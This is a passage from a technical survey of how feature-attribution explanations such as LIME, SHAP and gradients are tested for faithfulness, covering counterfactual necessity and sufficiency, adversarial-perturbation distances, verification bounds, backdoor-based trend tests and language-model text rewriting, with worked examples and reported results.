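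This gap comes more from how the generator estimates necessity than from the idea of necessity itself. If the features are spread evenly over their range, any x₁ below 0.889 flips the prediction, so α is 0.89. For x₂ the limit is 0.5, so α is 0.50. To measure sufficiency, we can hold one feature at 1 and vary the other. Holding x₁ at 1 preserves the prediction for half the values of x₂, while holding x₂ at 1 preserves it for only 11% of the values of x₁. x₁ ranks first on both probabilities, as it does in the attributions. But a generator succeeds once it finds a value that flips the prediction, so it measures whether such values exist, not how common they are. For the same reason, the estimated sufficiency is 0 for both features.

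SHAP's scores follow almost directly from β. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) prove that the quantity SHAP averages is itself a probability of sufficiency. In this example, the model outputs 1 for about 3% of random inputs. Fixing x₁ before x₂ raises that share from 3% to 50%, and fixing it after x₂ raises the share from 11% to 100%, so the Shapley value of x₁ is ½(0.47 + 0.89) = 0.68. The same calculation for x₂ gives ½(0.08 + 0.50) = 0.29. Both are very close to the values Mothilal and colleagues report, 0.69 and 0.28.

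### LIME and SHAP on three datasets

For the main experiment they used two generators. One was the search of Wachter and colleagues, restarted from new random points to get several counterfactuals. The other was DiCE (short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which finds all n together and rewards them for differing from one another:

$$\arg\min_{c_1,\dots,c_n}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{loss}\big(f(c_i), y\big) + \frac{\lambda_1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d(c_i, x) - \lambda_2\,\text{diversity}(c_1,\dots,c_n)$$

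The loss and distance terms serve the same purpose as in Wachter's objective. Without the diversity term, the search may return several near-copies of one counterfactual.

They trained models on three public datasets and tested 200 inputs from each. The models predicted whether someone earns more than $50,000 (Adult-Income, 8 features), whether a borrower repays (LendingClub, 8 features), and whether an applicant is a good credit risk (German-Credit, 20 features). For each input, they tested the three features that LIME or SHAP ranked highest, one at a time. As a benchmark, they let the generator change all the features outside the top three.

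On German-Credit, none of the top three features had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. The remaining features together had a necessity of almost 100%. Sufficiency was close to zero on both German-Credit and Adult-Income, because the generators could nearly always find counterfactuals without changing the feature being tested.

LendingClub was the exception, because one of its columns is a loan grade that the company assigns to predict repayment. LIME ranked the grade first for 98% of inputs and SHAP for 73%. When Mothilal and colleagues requested only one counterfactual, changing LIME's top feature flipped nearly every prediction, but the feature's necessity fell quickly as they requested more.

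Part of that fall occurs because a feature has a limited number of values. The grade has seven levels, so changing it alone can produce at most six different counterfactuals. When eight are requested, its necessity cannot exceed 75%, however heavily the model relies on it. For a yes-or-no feature, the limit would be 12.5%. The scores for n = 1 are therefore the easiest to interpret.

The choice of generator also affected sufficiency. With the LendingClub grade fixed, Wachter's search often failed to find several different counterfactuals, and each failure raised the measured sufficiency of the grade. With DiCE, sufficiency stayed below 20%.

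### One feature against seventeen

Mothilal and colleagues conclude that highly ranked features are often neither necessary nor sufficient. The figures support this conclusion when it is read literally. On German-Credit, changing the feature ranked most important usually does not change the decision.

These results are much weaker evidence that LIME and SHAP chose the wrong features, because a perfectly accurate attribution could also get them. The benchmark on German-Credit is a group of seventeen features, and a large group has many more ways to flip a prediction than any one of its members. If each of the seventeen had only a 20% chance of flipping the prediction alone, and these chances were independent, at least one would succeed for about 1 − 0.8¹⁷ = 98% of inputs, even if the generator changed only one feature at a time. Group size also affects the sufficiency test, because fixing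 only one feature leaves the other nineteen free to change.

Comparing single features with one another is fairer, and the results mostly favour the attributions. Features with higher scores generally had higher necessity. The one exception on the three datasets was LIME's second-ranked feature on Adult-Income, which was usually education. Mothilal and colleagues also let the generator change the top three features together. Necessity rose but still fell short of 100% when they requested more than one counterfactual. They did not run the same test on three randomly chosen features, which would have shown how much of the remaining shortfall was due to the attribution.

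Watson and colleagues compared groups of equal size. They kept k features of an input at their original values, filled in the rest from other rows of the data, and measured how often the prediction survived. This estimates β for a set of features by sampling, not by searching for exceptions. On 50 German-Credit inputs, for every k from 1 to 9, the best set of k features preserved the prediction more often than SHAP's top k. So SHAP's highest-scoring features are not the set that best secures the prediction. But Watson and colleagues picked the best set by the same measure they then used for the comparison, so no attribution could have beaten it by more than sampling error. Their search also covers every subset, which means about a million for 20 features and is out of the question for hundreds. (They criticise Mothilal and colleagues for assuming that features are independent, which matters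 when changing one column alone would make a row unrealistic.)

The necessity test seems to have revealed a real misranking in a larger example. Mothilal and colleagues applied it to a neural network that predicts whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. The network uses 222 features, 200 of which record whether the patient has a particular complaint. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature produced almost twice as many counterfactuals as changing its first or second. For about 26% of the patients, that third feature was the Emergency Severity Index, the urgency level that a triage nurse assigns. An earlier study also found the index among the three most informative features. However, the index has several levels and a complaint has only two, so changing the index allows more distinct counterfactuals, which could explain some of the difference.

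### Attributions made from counterfactuals

Counterfactuals can also provide feature attributions directly. Mothilal and colleagues generated several counterfactuals for each input and scored each feature by the fraction of them that changed it, reasoning that important features should change more often. They then compared these scores with those from LIME and SHAP.

The two-feature model shows a weakness in that reasoning, which is that frequency scores also count unnecessary changes. DiCE's scores were 0.975 for x₁ and 0.967 for x₂, so at least 94% of its counterfactuals changed both features, although changing either one is enough to change the prediction.

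On German-Credit, the correlation between DiCE's scores and those of LIME or SHAP was always below 0.25 and sometimes negative. DiCE's top two features were the number of credits a person already holds at the bank and the number of people they support, which LIME ranked 13th and 18th on average. Wachter's search ranked the credit amount first, while LIME ranked it 16th. The two counterfactual methods' scores correlated less with each other than Wachter's scores did with those of LIME and SHAP.

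Mothilal and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different notions of importance, with counterfactuals closer to necessity and attributions closer to sufficiency. That may explain part of the disagreement, but DiCE ranked the same two features first and second for 98% of the inputs. This uniformity across 200 applicants may come from the generator, for example if its distance measure counts changes to those two columns as small.

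One later refinement of the count, CounterShapley from *Calculating and Visualizing Counterfactual Feature Importance Values* (2023), takes a single counterfactual and uses Shapley values to divide the change in the model's score among the features it changes. A feature that barely moves the score gets little credit, however often it changes. The result still depends on which counterfactual the search found. In the two-feature model, x₁ gets all the credit when the counterfactual is (0.88, 1), and x₂ gets all of it when the counterfactual is (1, 0.49).

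In *FLEX*, Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark (2025) keep the frequency score but let the user set how large a change must be to count. They also compute the score for groups of similar inputs, in addition to whole datasets. To explain predictions of severe traffic accidents in Addis Ababa, they used DiCE to generate ten counterfactuals for each of 200 accidents. Their ranking of nine features resembles SHAP's, with a rank correlation that works out at 0.77. Driving experience came first, changing in 34% of counterfactuals on average, but the standard deviation across accidents was 24 percentage points. When scores vary this much, agreement between averages is weak evidence of agreement on single predictions. Mothilal and colleagues likewise found that LIME and SHAP agreed well on average for Adult-Income but often ranked features differently for individual people.

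The method of Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025), in *CID*, also uses attempts that fail. It generates 50 changed inputs that flip the prediction and 50 that don't, then estimates how the values of each feature are distributed in the two sets. If p and q are the two density curves, the feature's score is

$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p,q)\,dx}{\int \max(p,q)\,dx}$$

The score ranges from 0 for identical curves to 1 for curves that never overlap. Suppose the successful values are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the failed values have the same spread except that 5% of them lie between 2 and 5. The curves share an area of 0.95 and together cover 1.05, so the score is 1 − 0.95/1.05, or about 0.095. The feature gets little credit because it takes similar values whether or not the prediction flips. Unlike a frequency count, the score gives no credit for changes that are just as common among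 the failures.

Conti and colleagues tested CID on a diabetes dataset and a heart disease dataset. For diabetes, CID's top four features overlapped by 46 to 57% with those of DiCE, SHAP and LIME, which overlapped by 67 to 84% with each other. The researchers interpret the low overlap as a sign that CID gives a complementary view of the model. The dataset has only eight features, however, so two random sets of four would overlap by 50% on average. CID's overlap with the other methods was therefore about what a random ranking would produce.

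Their evidence that CID is the more faithful method comes from removal tests in which they replaced features with mean values. On diabetes, CID's comprehensiveness was 0.54, against 0.13 for both SHAP and LIME and 0.05 for DiCE. On heart disease, CID and LIME were level. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of masking may bias the results. The diabetes result is surprising because the model is a logistic regression. Picard and colleagues' reasoning about linear models implies that the best ranking for this test orders features by weight times distance from the mean. SHAP computes essentially that product for a linear model, so it should have been hard to beat. It may have scored lower because the comparison ranked features by the absolute value of their scores, which would put features that count against the prediction among the first removed.

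### Many counterfactuals for one input

All of these scores depend on which counterfactuals the generator returns, and one input usually has many. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000, whose loan application a model rejects. The model would accept a 30-year-old man with a temporary job and an income of €28,000, or a 31-year-old woman with a permanent job and an income of €26,000.

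The counterfactual with the man changes two features and the one with the older woman changes three, so a generator that minimises the number of changes returns the man. On rescaled features, the older woman is closer to the applicant (a distance of 1.025, compared with 1.044 for the man), so a generator that minimises distance returns her. An attribution that ranks gender first would match the first generator's output and contradict the second's, even though the model and the applicant are the same.

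The random seed can affect the counterfactuals a search finds as much as the objective does. DiCE has a random mode that swaps in values from other rows, changing one feature at first and then more, and stops at the first combination that flips the prediction. Hinns and colleagues ran it on Adult-Income with and without a ban on changing sensitive features such as sex and marital status. A search that always found the fewest changes could never make fewer under the ban, because any counterfactual the ban permits is also available without it. In 25 of 100 paired runs, however, the restricted search made fewer changes on average over the same 500 inputs. Switching between DiCE's search modes caused even more variation.

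Hinns and colleagues also generated ten counterfactuals per person and chose the one with the fewest changes, avoiding sex, relationship and marital status where possible. This choice involved more changes than the sparsest of the ten for only 8 of 100 people. For most people, then, a counterfactual could be as sparse as any of the ten without revealing whether the model uses those features. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) lists the explanations that ten different algorithms produced for one credit applicant, and these also vary widely.

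Having several routes to a loan may help an applicant, but it makes attributions harder to test. An accurate attribution may not match the counterfactual the search found, as with x₁x₂ at (1, 1), and an inaccurate one has many chances to match some counterfactual. Some of the variety is harmless, because two counterfactuals may change the same features to different values. In an example from Watson and colleagues, one counterfactual makes a person 91 and retired, and another makes them 44 and a teacher. They group counterfactuals by which features change. Averaging over many seeds makes the scores steadier, but the average still depends on the generator's distance measure and diversity term.

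### Comparing distances to the decision boundary

A more demanding test measures how far a feature has to move before the prediction flips. White and d'Avila Garcez (2019) do this in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* with a method called CLEAR. It moves one feature of the input in small steps, with the others fixed, until the model's prediction flips, which gives the true distance to the decision boundary along that feature. CLEAR also fits a regression to the model's outputs around the input, as LIME does, and solves the regression equation for the point where the prediction should flip. The fidelity error is the difference between the true distance and the regression's estimate.

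In one of their examples, a neural network gives a patient a 0.69 probability of diabetes. With the patient's blood pressure filled in, the regression puts the boundary where

$$-0.31\,G^2 + 1.73\,G - 0.04 = 0$$

G is the patient's glucose level on a rescaled axis. The relevant solution is about 0.025 and the patient's actual value is 0.537, so the regression predicts that glucose has to fall by 0.512. In the network it has to fall by 0.557, so the regression's prediction is off by 0.045.

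White and d'Avila Garcez ran the same check on LIME's regressions. The figures below are the shares of predicted distances that were within 0.25 of the true ones:

| Regression | Adult | Iris | Diabetes | Credit default | Breast cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 26% | 30% | 20% | 12% | 14% |
| CLEAR | 80% | 80% | 57% | 39% | 54% |
| CLEAR, with boundary points added | 80% | 99.8% | 77% | 55% | 81% |

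For the last row, they added the true boundary points to the data before fitting the regression and gave each one ten times the weight of an ordinary point. They then scored the regression on those same points, so the middle row is the fairer comparison with LIME.

LIME can score low even when its coefficients are right. On the credit data, its regressions classified more than 94% of the test inputs correctly, but their probability estimates were off by an average of 0.08. White and d'Avila Garcez give the example of an input for which the model's probability is 0.40 and LIME's estimate is 0.48. The decision boundary is at 0.50, so the true gap is 0.10 and LIME's is 0.02. Even with a perfect coefficient, LIME would underestimate the distance to the boundary fivefold. CLEAR avoids this by forcing its regression to pass through the model's output for the input. A user who only wants to know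 which feature matters most could still get the right answer from LIME.

White and d'Avila Garcez anticipate the objection that LIME's designers never meant it to predict distances. They reply that a satisfactory explanation must cover what would happen if things were different. The test can't assess SHAP, because a SHAP score doesn't predict the effect of changing a numeric feature by a given amount.

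Distances preserve information that flip counts lose. In the two-feature model, where both features had a necessity of 1, x₁ has to fall by 0.11 to reach the boundary and x₂ by 0.50. The true distances also don't depend on a choice among many counterfactuals, because the search moves along one feature at a time. Searching this way is practical for a table with a few dozen columns, but changing a single pixel in a photograph rarely flips the prediction, so a distance-based test there has to let many features change together.

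## Measuring the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction

*Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) introduces a distance test that lets many features change at once. The researcher picks a set S of features, holds all the others at their original values, and looks for the smallest change to S that makes the model predict a different class. Hsieh and colleagues call the size of that change Robustness-S.

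Let c(x) be the class the model predicts for input x, and let δ be the list of changes to its features. Then

$$\epsilon_S = \min_{\delta}\, \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that} \quad c(x+\delta) \neq c(x) \;\text{ and }\; \delta_i = 0 \text{ for every } i \notin S$$

The double bars stand for the length of δ. Hsieh and colleagues used the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

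One way to test an attribution is to take its top-ranked features as the relevant set and compute two distances, each the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. The necessity test changes only the relevant features, and a small distance is good. The sufficiency test holds the relevant features fixed and lets all the others change, and a large distance is good. On tabular data, the measured sufficiency of single features was often close to zero because the generator nearly always found some counterfactual. Distance still distinguishes two attributions in that case because it measures how far the search had to go to find one.

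An attribution doesn't specify how many features count as relevant, so Hsieh and colleagues repeat both measurements for the top 5% to 45% of features, in steps of 5%. They plot distance against set size and report the area under each curve. As the set grows, the necessity curve can only fall, because a larger set permits every change that a smaller one did, while the sufficiency curve can only rise.

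### Estimating the distance

Computing the exact minimum is intractable for modern networks, so Hsieh and colleagues estimate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for constructing adversarial perturbations. The researcher chooses a maximum length r. The search starts from the original input and repeatedly steps in the direction that most weakens the model's prediction. After each step, it resets any change outside S to zero and shrinks the total change to length r if it is longer. If the prediction flips within 100 steps, the researcher tries a smaller r. Otherwise, the researcher tries a larger one.

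This procedure gives only an upper bound. A flip at length 0.8 proves that the true minimum is at most 0.8, but the search may have missed another flip at 0.5. A missed flip makes the attribution look worse than it is when only the relevant features move, and better than it is when those features are fixed. An attribution can therefore get a good sufficiency score because the search got stuck.

Verification methods compute a lower bound on the smallest perturbation, a distance within which nothing can change the prediction. Hsieh and colleagues decided against these methods because they are slow and their bounds are often much looser.

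### Scores on digits, photographs and questions

The scores are averages over 100 random examples from each of three datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits), ImageNet, and Yahoo! Answers (text sorted into ten topics). One of the methods, expected gradients, averages integrated gradients over many baselines. Another ranks features using a counterfactual found by Wachter's search, with a limit on how many features may change. In the table, "fixed" means the relevant features stay unchanged (higher is better), and "moved" means only those features may change (lower is better).

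| Attribution | MNIST, fixed | MNIST, moved | ImageNet, fixed | ImageNet, moved | Yahoo, fixed | Yahoo, moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 88.00 | 91.72 | 27.13 | 45.53 | 1.97 | 2.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 85.98 | 91.97 | 26.01 | 46.28 | 1.86 | 3.14 |
| Expected gradients | 93.24 | 91.05 | 26.88 | 48.82 | 1.96 | 2.99 |
| SHAP | 75.48 | 101.49 | 18.25 | 60.02 | 1.81 | 3.34 |
| Leave-one-out | 74.14 | 104.38 | 22.29 | 58.46 | 1.74 | 4.04 |
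| Counterfactual | 69.88 | 102.81 | 27.12 | 46.10 | 1.95 | 2.96 |
| Random | 64.44 | 193.75 | 17.98 | 56.11 | 1.71 | 7.64 |
| Greedy-AS | 98.01 | 82.81 | 31.62 | 43.97 | 2.13 | 2.41 |

Greedy-AS, Hsieh and colleagues' own method, optimises these scores. It builds the relevant set in rounds, each time adding random subsets of the remaining features to the set, measuring the resulting distances, and fitting a regression to estimate each feature's average contribution. The top 5% then join the set. A simpler version that evaluated features one at a time scored 171.56 on MNIST when only the relevant pixels could change, about twice as bad as Greedy-AS, because it ignored interactions between pixels.

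Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that they are not surprised Greedy-AS ranks first. On ImageNet, when only the relevant pixels are perturbed, its lead over plain gradients and the counterfactual ranking is not statistically significant.

On ImageNet, holding SHAP's top pixels fixed makes the prediction barely harder to flip than holding random pixels fixed. When only SHAP's top pixels can change, flipping the prediction takes a larger perturbation than when only random pixels can change. Random pixels are a stronger baseline than they sound because they are spread over the whole image, so some usually fall on the object.

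The counterfactual ranking does well on ImageNet but is close to random on MNIST when its pixels are fixed. A single counterfactual shows one way to change the prediction to another class, and preventing that change may not prevent others.

Plain gradients, which researchers usually include only as a baseline, beat SHAP and leave-one-out in every column here. Hsieh and colleagues conjecture that gradients benefit from not assuming a reference value, whereas leave-one-out, for example, replaces features with zero. A linear model suggests a more direct reason.

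### Sensitivity and contribution

Suppose a model computes the score w·x + b and predicts the positive class when the score is above zero. Let m be the score of a positive input, called its margin. To reach the decision boundary, the changes must lower the score by m:

$$\sum_{i \in S} w_i \delta_i = -m$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of length ‖δ‖ can lower the score by at most ‖w_S‖·‖δ‖, where w_S is the list of weights in S. The most efficient change moves each feature in proportion to its weight, with δᵢ = −m·wᵢ/‖w_S‖², and its length is

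$$\epsilon_S = \frac{m}{\|w_S\|} = \frac{m}{\sqrt{\sum_{i \in S} w_i^2}}$$

The feature values affect this distance only through the margin, which is the same for every choice of S. So at every set size, the best ranking for both of Hsieh and colleagues' scores orders the features by the absolute value of their weights. In a linear model, those weights are the plain gradient.

A linear model with weights (3, 1, 0.5) and bias b = −0.8 gives the input (0.2, 1.5, 0.2) a margin of 0.6 + 1.5 + 0.1 − 0.8 = 1.4.

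| Feature | Weight × value | Distance if only this feature moves | Distance if only this feature is fixed | Score after setting it to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.47 | 1.25 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.40 | 0.46 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.80 | 0.44 | 1.3 |

Feature 1 ranks first on both distances because moving it by only 0.47 flips the prediction. But setting features to zero flips the prediction only for feature 2, which supplied most of the score. Robustness-S favors attributions that find the features to which the output is most sensitive, whereas Picard and colleagues' proof implies that deletion with a zero baseline favors those that find the features contributing most to the score. An attribution can therefore be accurate about sensitivity and score poorly on a test of contribution, or the reverse. This is one case of what Sarpong and Commey mean when they call the existing measures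 of faithfulness inequivalent.

Sensitivity also depends on units. Recording feature 1 in units that make its values ten times as large lowers its weight to 0.3 and raises its distance to 4.67, the largest of the three, but leaves its contribution at 0.6. This matters little for images, because all pixels share one scale. For tabular data, researchers need a correction like the one in Wachter's distance, which divides each change by the feature's typical variation.

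Experiments on text support the distinction. Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, ran the necessity half of the test on 200 texts from each of three datasets, using PGD to perturb the embeddings of the top-ranked words. These are their results for two attributions of a BiLSTM, a type of recurrent network. A lower perturbation score is better, and so is higher comprehensiveness:

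| Dataset | Perturbation, gradient | Perturbation, gradient × input | Comprehensiveness, gradient | Comprehensiveness, gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 3.448 | 4.327 | 0.196 | 0.520 |
| Yelp | 9.438 | 11.719 | 0.139 | 0.610 |
| AG News | 10.485 | 13.286 | 0.061 | 0.345 |

The gradient beat the other methods in every comparison on perturbation but did worse than them on removal each time. On AG News, a set of news articles, its comprehensiveness was no better than the 0.062 of a random ranking. With BERT, the gradient beat gradient times input on both measures, but LIME still had the best comprehensiveness and needed larger perturbations than the gradient on all three datasets.

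Part of the gap comes from how the two methods treat words that count against the prediction. Yin and colleagues' gradient score is the length of a vector, so it is never negative. Gradient times input can be negative, which puts opposing words at the bottom of the ranking. In the film review, deleting "drags" would not lower the model's output for "positive", so selecting it does not raise the comprehensiveness score. A perturbation that moves "drags" towards something harsher might still flip the prediction. Yin and colleagues describe a similar case with the word "hate" in a text that the model classifies as positive.

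The researchers also tried the test on a parser, a model that works out a sentence's grammatical structure. In "I saw a cat with a telescope", the word "telescope" indicates that "with" belongs to "saw". If the noun were "tail", "with" would belong to "cat". The parser has to use that noun to place "with", so the noun serves as a rough answer key, and the gradient-based methods tended to rank it near the top. Perturbing the important words disturbed the rest of the parse less than removing them did. The parses before and after had a similarity of 0.95 to 0.96 for perturbation and 0.79 to 0.82 for removal.

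### Adversarial perturbations as counterfactuals

PGD returns a counterfactual input, but the definition of Robustness-S doesn't require that input to be realistic. In the linear example, feature 1 has to fall to −0.27 to flip the prediction. If the features were pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, no such image could exist, and lowering the pixel to 0 would leave the prediction unchanged. In text, PGD can move an embedding to a point that doesn't correspond to any word.

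The effect of a well-chosen perturbation can also grow exponentially with a network's depth, even where each layer behaves almost linearly, as Elliott (2021) notes in *Explaining Classifiers Using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball*. Elliott therefore regularises the perturbation over the network's internal layers. As the regularisation extends to higher layers, the perturbation becomes more compact and better centred on the object. Hsieh and colleagues' search has no such restriction, so some of the pixels it scores highly may matter only because the network amplifies small errors at those pixels.

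Random noise can be enough to change a fragile model's prediction. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, added random noise of up to 0.05 to the pixels of an image, and the classifier got about half of the noisy copies wrong. With noise of up to 0.06, it got 85% wrong. For a model like that, a small change to most sets of pixels would probably change the prediction. Robustness-S scores from different models are therefore not comparable. Comparisons between attributions of the same model are more reliable, because the model's fragility is the same for each attribution.

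Kiourti and colleagues also object that scoring by Robustness-S is biased towards Greedy-AS, which optimises it. That is a good reason to ignore Greedy-AS's first place, but it doesn't affect the order of the other methods. They propose measuring instead whether similar inputs get similar attributions. They count two images as similar only if both the pixels and the model's raw outputs for the predicted class are close, and they train an image generator to produce such pairs. By contrast, *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) tests whether the attribution changes when an attack on the model succeeds.

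Hsieh and colleagues accept that Greedy-AS picks out the regions most vulnerable to attack, but argue that these regions may still be meaningful. They support this with a targeted version of the test, in which the perturbation must change the prediction to a specific class, called the foil. For a handwritten 7 with 9 as the foil, Greedy-AS highlights the black area at the upper left, where white pixels would make the digit resemble a 9. With 2 as the foil, it highlights the lower right, where a horizontal stroke would turn the 7 into a 2.

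These pictures show that the attributions are plausible, which is weak evidence of faithfulness. The same applies to a study in which 30 people marked the keywords in short texts. Greedy-AS attributions matched their keywords best, with an average precision of 0.76 against 0.73 for expected gradients.

Hsieh and colleagues' other evidence comes from removal tests. When they replaced pixels with random values, Greedy-AS had the best insertion and deletion scores on MNIST. On ImageNet, SHAP had a better deletion score than Greedy-AS (143.27 against 219.52, where lower is better), and they suspect that SHAP benefited from adversarial artefacts. Others make the same objection to Robustness-S. The MNIST result depends on the replacement value. When pixels were replaced with black, Greedy-AS had a deletion score of 252.44, compared with 66.36 for SHAP and 214.81 for plain gradients.

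One defense of the test doesn't require the perturbations to look sensible. If nudging certain pixels flips the model's prediction, the model is sensitive to those pixels, and a faithful attribution should arguably reflect that sensitivity, however odd it looks. This defense is convincing for someone who wants to find a model's weak points, but less so for someone who wants to know what evidence the model used, because, as Hase and colleagues argued about out-of-distribution inputs, readers expect an attribution to describe what the model learned from its data.

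### Checking every perturbation at once

If an attack fails, a perturbation that flips the prediction may still exist. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) therefore replaces the attack with verification. Its attribution method, EVA, builds on the same idea as Robustness-S. Given the range within which each pixel may vary, EVA calculates a range that is certain to contain each neuron's output, layer by layer, up to the class scores, so one calculation covers every allowed perturbation.

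EVA starts from a quantity that Fel and colleagues call adversarial overlap. Let B be the set of all perturbations up to a chosen size, and let c be the predicted class. The overlap is the largest lead that any other class c′ can gain over c:

$$AO(x, B) = \max_{\delta \in B,\; c' \neq c} \big[f_{c'}(x+\delta) - f_c(x+\delta)\big]$$

Verification gives an upper bound on this lead, written with a bar. If the bound is zero or less, no perturbation in B can flip the prediction. The importance of a group of pixels u is the amount by which the bound drops when those pixels must stay fixed:

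$$\mathrm{EVA}(u) = \overline{AO}(x, B) - \overline{AO}(x, B_u)$$

In the linear example, suppose each feature can move by up to 0.5, and treat the negative of the score as the other class's lead. With all three features free, the lead can reach −1.4 + 0.5 × (3 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.85, so a flip is possible. With feature 1 fixed, it can reach only −0.65, which rules out a flip. With feature 2 fixed, it can reach 0.35, and with feature 3 fixed, 0.60. The importance scores are the drops from 0.85, which are 1.5, 0.5 and 0.25 for features 1, 2 and 3. They are in the same order as the weights, so EVA also measures sensitivity.

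For a real network the bounds are loose, and looser bounds give worse attributions. On MNIST, the simplest method of calculating them gave an average overlap of 4.58 and a deletion score of 0.148. Combining three methods reduced these to 1.55 and 0.089. Each bound is guaranteed, but EVA subtracts one upper bound from another, and the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true difference.

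Fel and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, EVA ranks the features that make up the closest adversarial perturbation above all others. EVA therefore achieves the best possible Robustness-S once the relevant set is large enough to include all of these features. But the closest perturbation may change nearly every pixel, as it does in a linear model with no zero weights, and in that case the theorem is of very little use for small sets.

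This kind of verification doesn't yet scale well to networks as large as those used on ImageNet. For those networks, Fel and colleagues sample random perturbations, record the range of values at a late layer, and verify only the rest of the network. Sampling can miss extreme values, so this version doesn't provide the guarantee that full verification does.

Fel and colleagues compared EVA with Greedy-AS and other methods on 500 images per dataset, using PGD to estimate Robustness-S. Greedy-AS had the best (lowest) Robustness-S on all three image datasets, with 0.061 on MNIST against 0.069 for EVA. Fel and colleagues attribute its lead on MNIST to the use of PGD both to build the Greedy-AS ranking and to score it. On deletion and insertion, Greedy-AS was the worst method they tested on MNIST, which contradicts Hsieh and colleagues' results even though both groups replaced pixels with random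 values. The two groups used different networks, and Fel and colleagues scored blocks of pixels in a 12-by-12 grid, so either difference could explain the disagreement.

Plain gradients had better (lower) Robustness-S scores than gradient times input on all three datasets. The difference was small on MNIST (0.071 against 0.074) and large on CIFAR-10 (0.026 against 0.095).

### Trend-based testing

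*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) rejects perturbation tests more broadly. It lists Robustness-S among the methods that need altered inputs, and argues that nobody can guarantee that such inputs stay within the model's training distribution.

He and colleagues measured the effects of removal and insertion. In a model that detects vulnerable code, removing the top 20% of words, as ranked by either plain gradients or integrated gradients, lowered the output by about 72 percentage points, but removing a random 20% lowered it by 88. On CIFAR-10, an automatic detector flagged as out-of-distribution 10% of the original images, 64% of the images with important pixels removed, and nearly 100% of those with important pixels pasted onto black. They did not report the share flagged for Robustness-S. It could be far lower, because Robustness-S uses inputs much closer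 to the originals.

They instead propose three tests that compare an attribution with a trend the researcher already knows. Two of the tests use a backdoor, a small pattern that the model learns to associate with one class. In their image experiments, the pattern is a white square in the corner.

- In the evolving-model-with-backdoor test, the researcher saves copies of the model while it learns the backdoor. As the model's output for the backdoor class rises, the attribution should place more of its top features on the square.
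- In the partial-trigger test, the model stays the same, and the researcher adds the square to an image in steps, from 10% to 100% of its pixels.
- The evolving-model test has no backdoor. The researcher saves copies during ordinary training and checks whether the attribution changes a lot while the training loss is changing a lot, then settles as the loss does.

Each score is the correlation between the two trends. Integrated gradients averaged 0.62 over the three tests on CIFAR-10, and leave-one-out with a sliding square averaged 0.71. A combination of integrated gradients and SmoothGrad-Squared also averaged 0.71 and was the most consistent method across tasks.

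Plain gradients were erratic. Their correlation was 0.979 in one example of the first test but −0.880 in an example of the partial-trigger test, where integrated gradients reached 0.948. Saturation may be the cause. Once most of the square is in place, the model's confidence is already near its maximum and more pixels hardly change the output, so the gradient on the square shrinks even though the square is responsible for the prediction. If so, the partial-trigger test gives higher scores to attributions that measure contribution, and a method that does well on Robustness-S can fail it.

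Trend tests also have weaknesses. The backdoor tests show only whether an attribution can find a conspicuous planted pattern, and partial squares may be unlike anything in the training data of a model trained on complete ones. The evolving-model test doesn't check which features an attribution selects, so a method could pass if its attributions change at the right times but highlight the wrong pixels. He et al. recommend 5 to 10 saved models or inputs per trend, which gives few points for calculating a correlation. The evolving-model test also needs copies of the model saved during the original training, so someone who has only the finished model can't run it.

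## Rewriting the important words until the prediction flips

A perturbed embedding may not match any real word, but a language model can fill a gap in a text with words that fit. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh use this ability to test attributions. They hide the words that an attribution ranks highest, use a second language model to replace them, and record how much of the text has to be rewritten before the prediction flips. The test draws on four earlier works.

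### From likely words to targeted edits

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) raised the out-of-distribution problem for text in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, using the review "It's also, clearly, great fun." Their classifier gives the review a 0.979 probability of being positive. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowers this to 0.890, so leave-one-out erasure gives that comma a score of 0.089.

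Their solution, input marginalization, tries every word that BERT considers likely in that position and averages the outputs, weighting each by its likelihood:

$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_{w} p(y \mid w, x_{-i})\; p(w \mid x_{-i})$$

Here x₋ᵢ is the text with a gap at position i, and w is a candidate word. Replacing the comma with "a" leaves the output at 0.977. Replacing it with "not" lowers the output to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a likelihood of only 0.002, so it hardly affects the average. Words that human annotators had marked as neutral scored 0.053 on average with this method, compared with 0.175 with erasure.

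Kim and colleagues also tested attributions this way, replacing the top-ranked words with words sampled from BERT. They stopped at 20% of the text because BERT's replacements get worse as more words are missing. Marginalization beat erasure (0.497 against 0.528, where lower is better), but the test makes the same kind of replacement as marginalization. Sampled words may also mean the same as the originals. If BERT replaces "superb" with "great", the prediction should stay the same even if the word was important.

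An editor that aims for a different class avoids that last problem. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, trained the language model T5 to fill gaps in a text when given a label. To flip a prediction, MiCE hides the words with the largest gradients, gives T5 the label of the other class, and samples 15 versions. It uses binary search to look for the smallest share of hidden words, up to 55%, that flips the prediction. If none does, MiCE starts another round from the three most promising versions, for up to three rounds.

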